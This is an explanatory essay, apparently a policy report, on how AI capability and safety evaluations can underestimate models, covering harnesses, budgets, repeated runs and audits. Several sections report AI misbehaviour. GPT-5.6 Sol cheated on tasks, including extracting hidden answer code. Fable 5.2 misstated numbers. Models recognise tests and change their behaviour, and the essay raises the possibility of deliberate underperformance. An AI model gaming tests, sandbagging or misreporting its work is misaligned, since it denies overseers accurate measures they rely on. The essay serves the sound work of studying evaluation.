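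As with tests for rare behaviour, repetition adds less when the attempts aren't independent. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro, a model from 2025, on the same 48 very hard mathematics problems. The model solved six problems in each run and eight different problems across the two. If it had been equally likely to solve every problem, it would have solved about 11.

### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

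ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports two best scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The difference came from the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and carries out its moves. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed for its own models.

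| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

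An 80% threshold would cover Astra under one harness and exempt it under the other, whatever the reasoning effort. The higher-scoring runs also cost less, so an evaluator can't assume that the most expensive run gives the best result. On the Standard harness, Astra scored lower with low reasoning effort than with none.

OpenAI had noticed the problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and condense its history. OpenAI stood to gain from a higher score, but ARC Prize's runs with Astra later showed that the harness matters as much as OpenAI claimed.

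Comparing scores from different harnesses can also make progress look faster than it was. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects a widespread comparison, which the news site had itself repeated, between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and Astra's came from a different one. On the Standard harness, Astra scored about 8 times as high as Sol, not nearly 13 times as the mismatched scores suggest.

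ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third setup, where it could write and run its own code. For one maze game, the model built separate programs for navigation, combat and tracking moving guards. ARC Prize attributes this result to the model and its tools combined, and warns against comparing it with the human results because the people it tested had no such tools. But an attacker would have such tools, so a regulator worried about attacks would also want results like this.

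### Sixty-eight open problems

Mathematics shows more clearly what a larger budget can achieve, because a computer can check a formal proof. FrontierMath Erdős consists of 68 conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. It gets one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

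Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of 68 problems and four other leading models solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets and different setups, which brought its total to five.

| Problem number | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
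| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The two problems in the official score were the ones Astra solved every time. If its true success rate on each of the last two problems was one in three, a single attempt at each would miss both 44% of the time, even with enough money. Epoch AI also made 172 attempts at 56 other problems, all of which failed. That suggests most of those problems were beyond the model, but it isn't strong evidence about any particular one, because three failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 63% at 95% confidence.

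A pricing mistake showed how much the budget matters. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so the harness used GPT-5.6 Sol's, which were about half as high. Attempts that were supposed to stop at $300 ran to between $545 and $572. One of them solved problem 1 for $405, and Adamczewski and Bloom removed that solution from the official score. With a $500 limit, Astra would have scored three out of 68. Removing the solution didn't fully correct the mistake, because the model had paced its work to a budget that looked larger than $300.

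The scores may also understate mathematical ability because a model can find a correct argument but run out of money before it has written the argument in Lean. When an OpenAI model settled a different Erdős problem earlier in 2026, its ordinary proof took 18 pages, but the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines. The test therefore doesn't isolate the ability to *find* new mathematics, which a regulator might want to measure.

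But more tools don't always help. Adamczewski and Bloom gave their models a library of 476,000 mathematics papers and let them delegate work to copies of themselves. Neither feature had improved accuracy in an earlier test on other open problems, but the researchers kept both in case later models could use them better.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. An official who took the 3% score published on 1 September as a limit on what AI could soon do would have been badly wrong. But the 17 solutions aren't a score for any one model, and outsiders don't know how many attempts failed or how much money was spent. Adamczewski and Bloom make this complaint about announced results in general, calling them "a numerator without a denominator".

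### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

The main difficulty in testing GPT-5.6 Sol was deciding how to score its results. On its software tasks, METR (2026) found more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden strategy. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

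| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

If the time horizon doubles every four months, the gap between 11.3 and 71 hours equals more than ten months of progress, and the gap between 11.3 and 270 hours equals about a year and a half. A regulator who changed the marking rule between two models could therefore create an apparent capability jump or hide a real one.

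None of the three ways of scoring attempts where Sol cheated measures its true ability. Counting them as failures may understate it, because Sol might have been able to do the work properly. Excluding them avoids assuming that it couldn't, but left METR with no data on several long tasks that would have been especially informative. Counting them as successes gives Sol credit for work it didn't do.

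The two higher figures are also extrapolations from very little data. METR's suite has 228 tasks, and The Decoder notes that only five are meant to take 16 hours or more. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. Judging by other benchmark results and the long-term trend, it concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research, although the figure of 270 hours would have suggested that it was.

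### Which score to use

The highest score is the right choice for a cautious regulator when it comes from conditions that an attacker could reproduce, since a miss can be far worse than a false alarm. If a customer can switch on the features behind Astra's 99.9%, nobody should treat 62.7% as the limit of what that customer can do. But a high score that comes from faulty marking, an unrealistic budget or the luckiest of many runs isn't a cautious estimate of the ability in question.

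| Regulator's question | Suitable conditions |
|---|---|
| Is this model more capable than the last one? | The same harness, budget and marking for both |
| What can a customer do with it? | The developer's own tools and settings |
| What could a well-funded attacker do? | The best available tools, and as many attempts as the attacker could afford and check |
| Can it do long research tasks properly? | Cheating marked as failure, with the other treatments reported alongside |
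| Can it get around the controls on a test? | A separate count of successful exploits |

Sol's exploits are useful evidence for the last question, even though they are weak evidence of its skill at ordinary research. An evaluator would lose this evidence by deleting the cheating attempts and obscure it by including them in the time horizon, which measures something else.

For Erdős problems, the fixed budget is best for comparing models, while the extra attempts show what is possible. Five solutions cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 each, including the failed attempts. That may be too expensive for a lone hobbyist but cheap for a government or a large criminal group.

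### A null result in the laboratory

For biological weapons, a regulator needs to know what people can do with a model's help, and human trials are slow and expensive to repeat. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of novices. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience were given harmless tasks that modelled parts of the work needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading AI models with the safety classifiers switched off.

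The main outcome was completing three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without AI (6.6%). With only nine successes in total, the comparison is too imprecise to show that AI doesn't help. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. At the top of that interval, AI would raise the completion rate from 6.6% to about 17%.

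Hong and colleagues planned the trial around completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but far fewer people finished. Given the rate they observed without AI, they estimate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the completion rate to about 12%.

The researchers also used a statistical model to combine results from all five tasks, and estimated that AI would make a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison. Still, people with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, which fits a modest benefit better than none.

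The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 could not turn most novices into competent virologists. Experts and superforecasters expected too much in this case, predicting completion rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. Many participants struggled to get good help from the models. Two fifths of those with AI never uploaded an image for it to analyse, and both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model.

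The trial is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, or about users skilled at working with them. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. They left out some of the hardest practical parts of a real project, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so the danger could also be lower than the trial suggests. A company that cited this trial to rule out that a new model could help with weapons would be relying on a wide interval from a test of old models and inexperienced users.

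### When a model recognises a test

If a model behaves differently because it has recognised a test, better tools and more people won't correct its score. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six OpenAI models behaved in a safety test and in similar situations from real use. The test measured whether a model respected warnings it came across during a task.

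Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Depending on the model, the written reasoning mentioned being in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases. It also did so in 4.6% to 23.5% of cases from real use, so the models sometimes suspected a test when there wasn't one.

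A model's belief about the purpose of the test seemed to matter more than whether it recognised that it was being tested. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they guessed it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in the material, presumably because they mistook the warning for one of those instructions. When Hsu and Arnesen checked this with an experiment, telling the models only that they were in a test made no significant difference. Naming the right purpose substantially raised the success rate, and naming the wrong one substantially lowered it.

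The experiment makes the explanation more convincing than the correlations alone. But the test cases only approximately matched real ones, as Hsu and Arnesen acknowledge, and outsiders can't repeat the comparison without OpenAI's private records.

Recognising a test can also make a model look better than it is. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment using a task with a tempting shortcut. Adding one line saying the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the share of runs in which Fable 5.2 took the shortcut from 34% to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the same line cut it only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and the author calls it very tentative, but such a large difference between the two versions is a good reason to repeat the experiment.

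OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published on 3 December, accepts that when a model recognises a test, the company may overestimate or underestimate how often the model will misbehave in real use. Infobae reports that, according to OpenAI, each generation of models is better at recognising tests, so a test that looks realistic to one model may look artificial to the next. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that Chinese models had gone within months from almost never recognising tests to doing so nearly as often as American ones.

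These studies mostly concern models' behaviour rather than their capability. A model that recognised a capability test could also deliberately underperform, and repeating the test would not stop its score from understating its ability. Recognition has raised some safety results and lowered others, so a regulator can't correct for it by adding a fixed number of points. The regulator can at least ask evaluators to report how often a model appeared to recognise the test, and to compare the test results with records of real use.

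### An audit in six steps

Most of the methods for catching an underestimate already exist, but evaluators rarely combine all of them in one audit.

An auditor should begin by writing down the decision rule. Suppose a regulator wants extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 16 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would be below the line on METR's standard estimate of 11.3 hours and above it on either of the other estimates. If the rule used the upper end of the 95% interval, Sol would be above the line even under the standard method, because that interval reaches 40 hours. Anyone who chose the rule after seeing these results would in effect be deciding whether Sol needs extra safeguards. Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome before the trial began, and their analysis plan before they knew which participants had used AI. Setting the rule in advance takes some staff time, and the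 auditor can't adjust it later.

The next step is to vary the tools and the budget. ARC Prize now reports scores from both of its harnesses. It ran Astra on each harness at six levels of reasoning effort, and the 12 runs cost about $360,000 in total. An auditor with less money could try each harness at one or two levels and spend more only where the results differ.

Then the auditor should repeat the runs. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes four runs per problem on a separate set of open mathematics problems. Repetition quickly gets expensive. All the attempts at Erdős problems cost about 11 times as much as the roughly $20,000 benchmark run. Repeats are most useful on tasks close to the model's limit, since the auditor learns little from repeating a task that the model always completes or never starts properly.

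Someone also has to read the transcripts, the full records of what the model did. Without them, METR couldn't have separated cheating from honest success. In peralice's tests, some apparent marking errors turned out on closer reading to be cases of cheating, in which Fable 5.2 had misstated the numbers its code used. Evaluators don't usually publish how long this reading takes. If an auditor ran each of METR's 228 tasks five times and spent about 20 minutes on each transcript, the reading would take about 380 hours, or nearly ten working weeks for one person. The auditor could start with surprising successes and failures on tasks the model should have managed.

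The report should give an upper bound as well as a best estimate. METR already publishes ranges. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model from late 2025, it estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Even the upper end is well below the hypothetical 16-hour threshold. Calculating a bound takes almost no extra work once the runs exist. Basing decisions on it will produce more false alarms than using the best estimate, especially when an auditor has run too few tests to narrow the range.

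Finally, a second team should repeat the work, preferably with its own harness, though this is the step furthest from normal practice. Transluce, a group that studies AI behaviour, describes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* a six-week project in which its staff will work at OpenAI and review the company's own alignment tests. Such a review is valuable but less demanding than repeating a capability test independently. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but objects that they fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

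A second team roughly doubles the cost of any work it repeats, and someone has to pay for it. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, although companies provide access and tokens. METR also depends on the companies' permission. For example, OpenAI had the right to review METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol and could have blocked conclusions based on confidential information. METR says it changed none of its conclusions, but warns the public not to rely on the arrangement as formal oversight. If California does license auditors, it could require contracts that let the second team publish its score and upper bound without the developer's approval.
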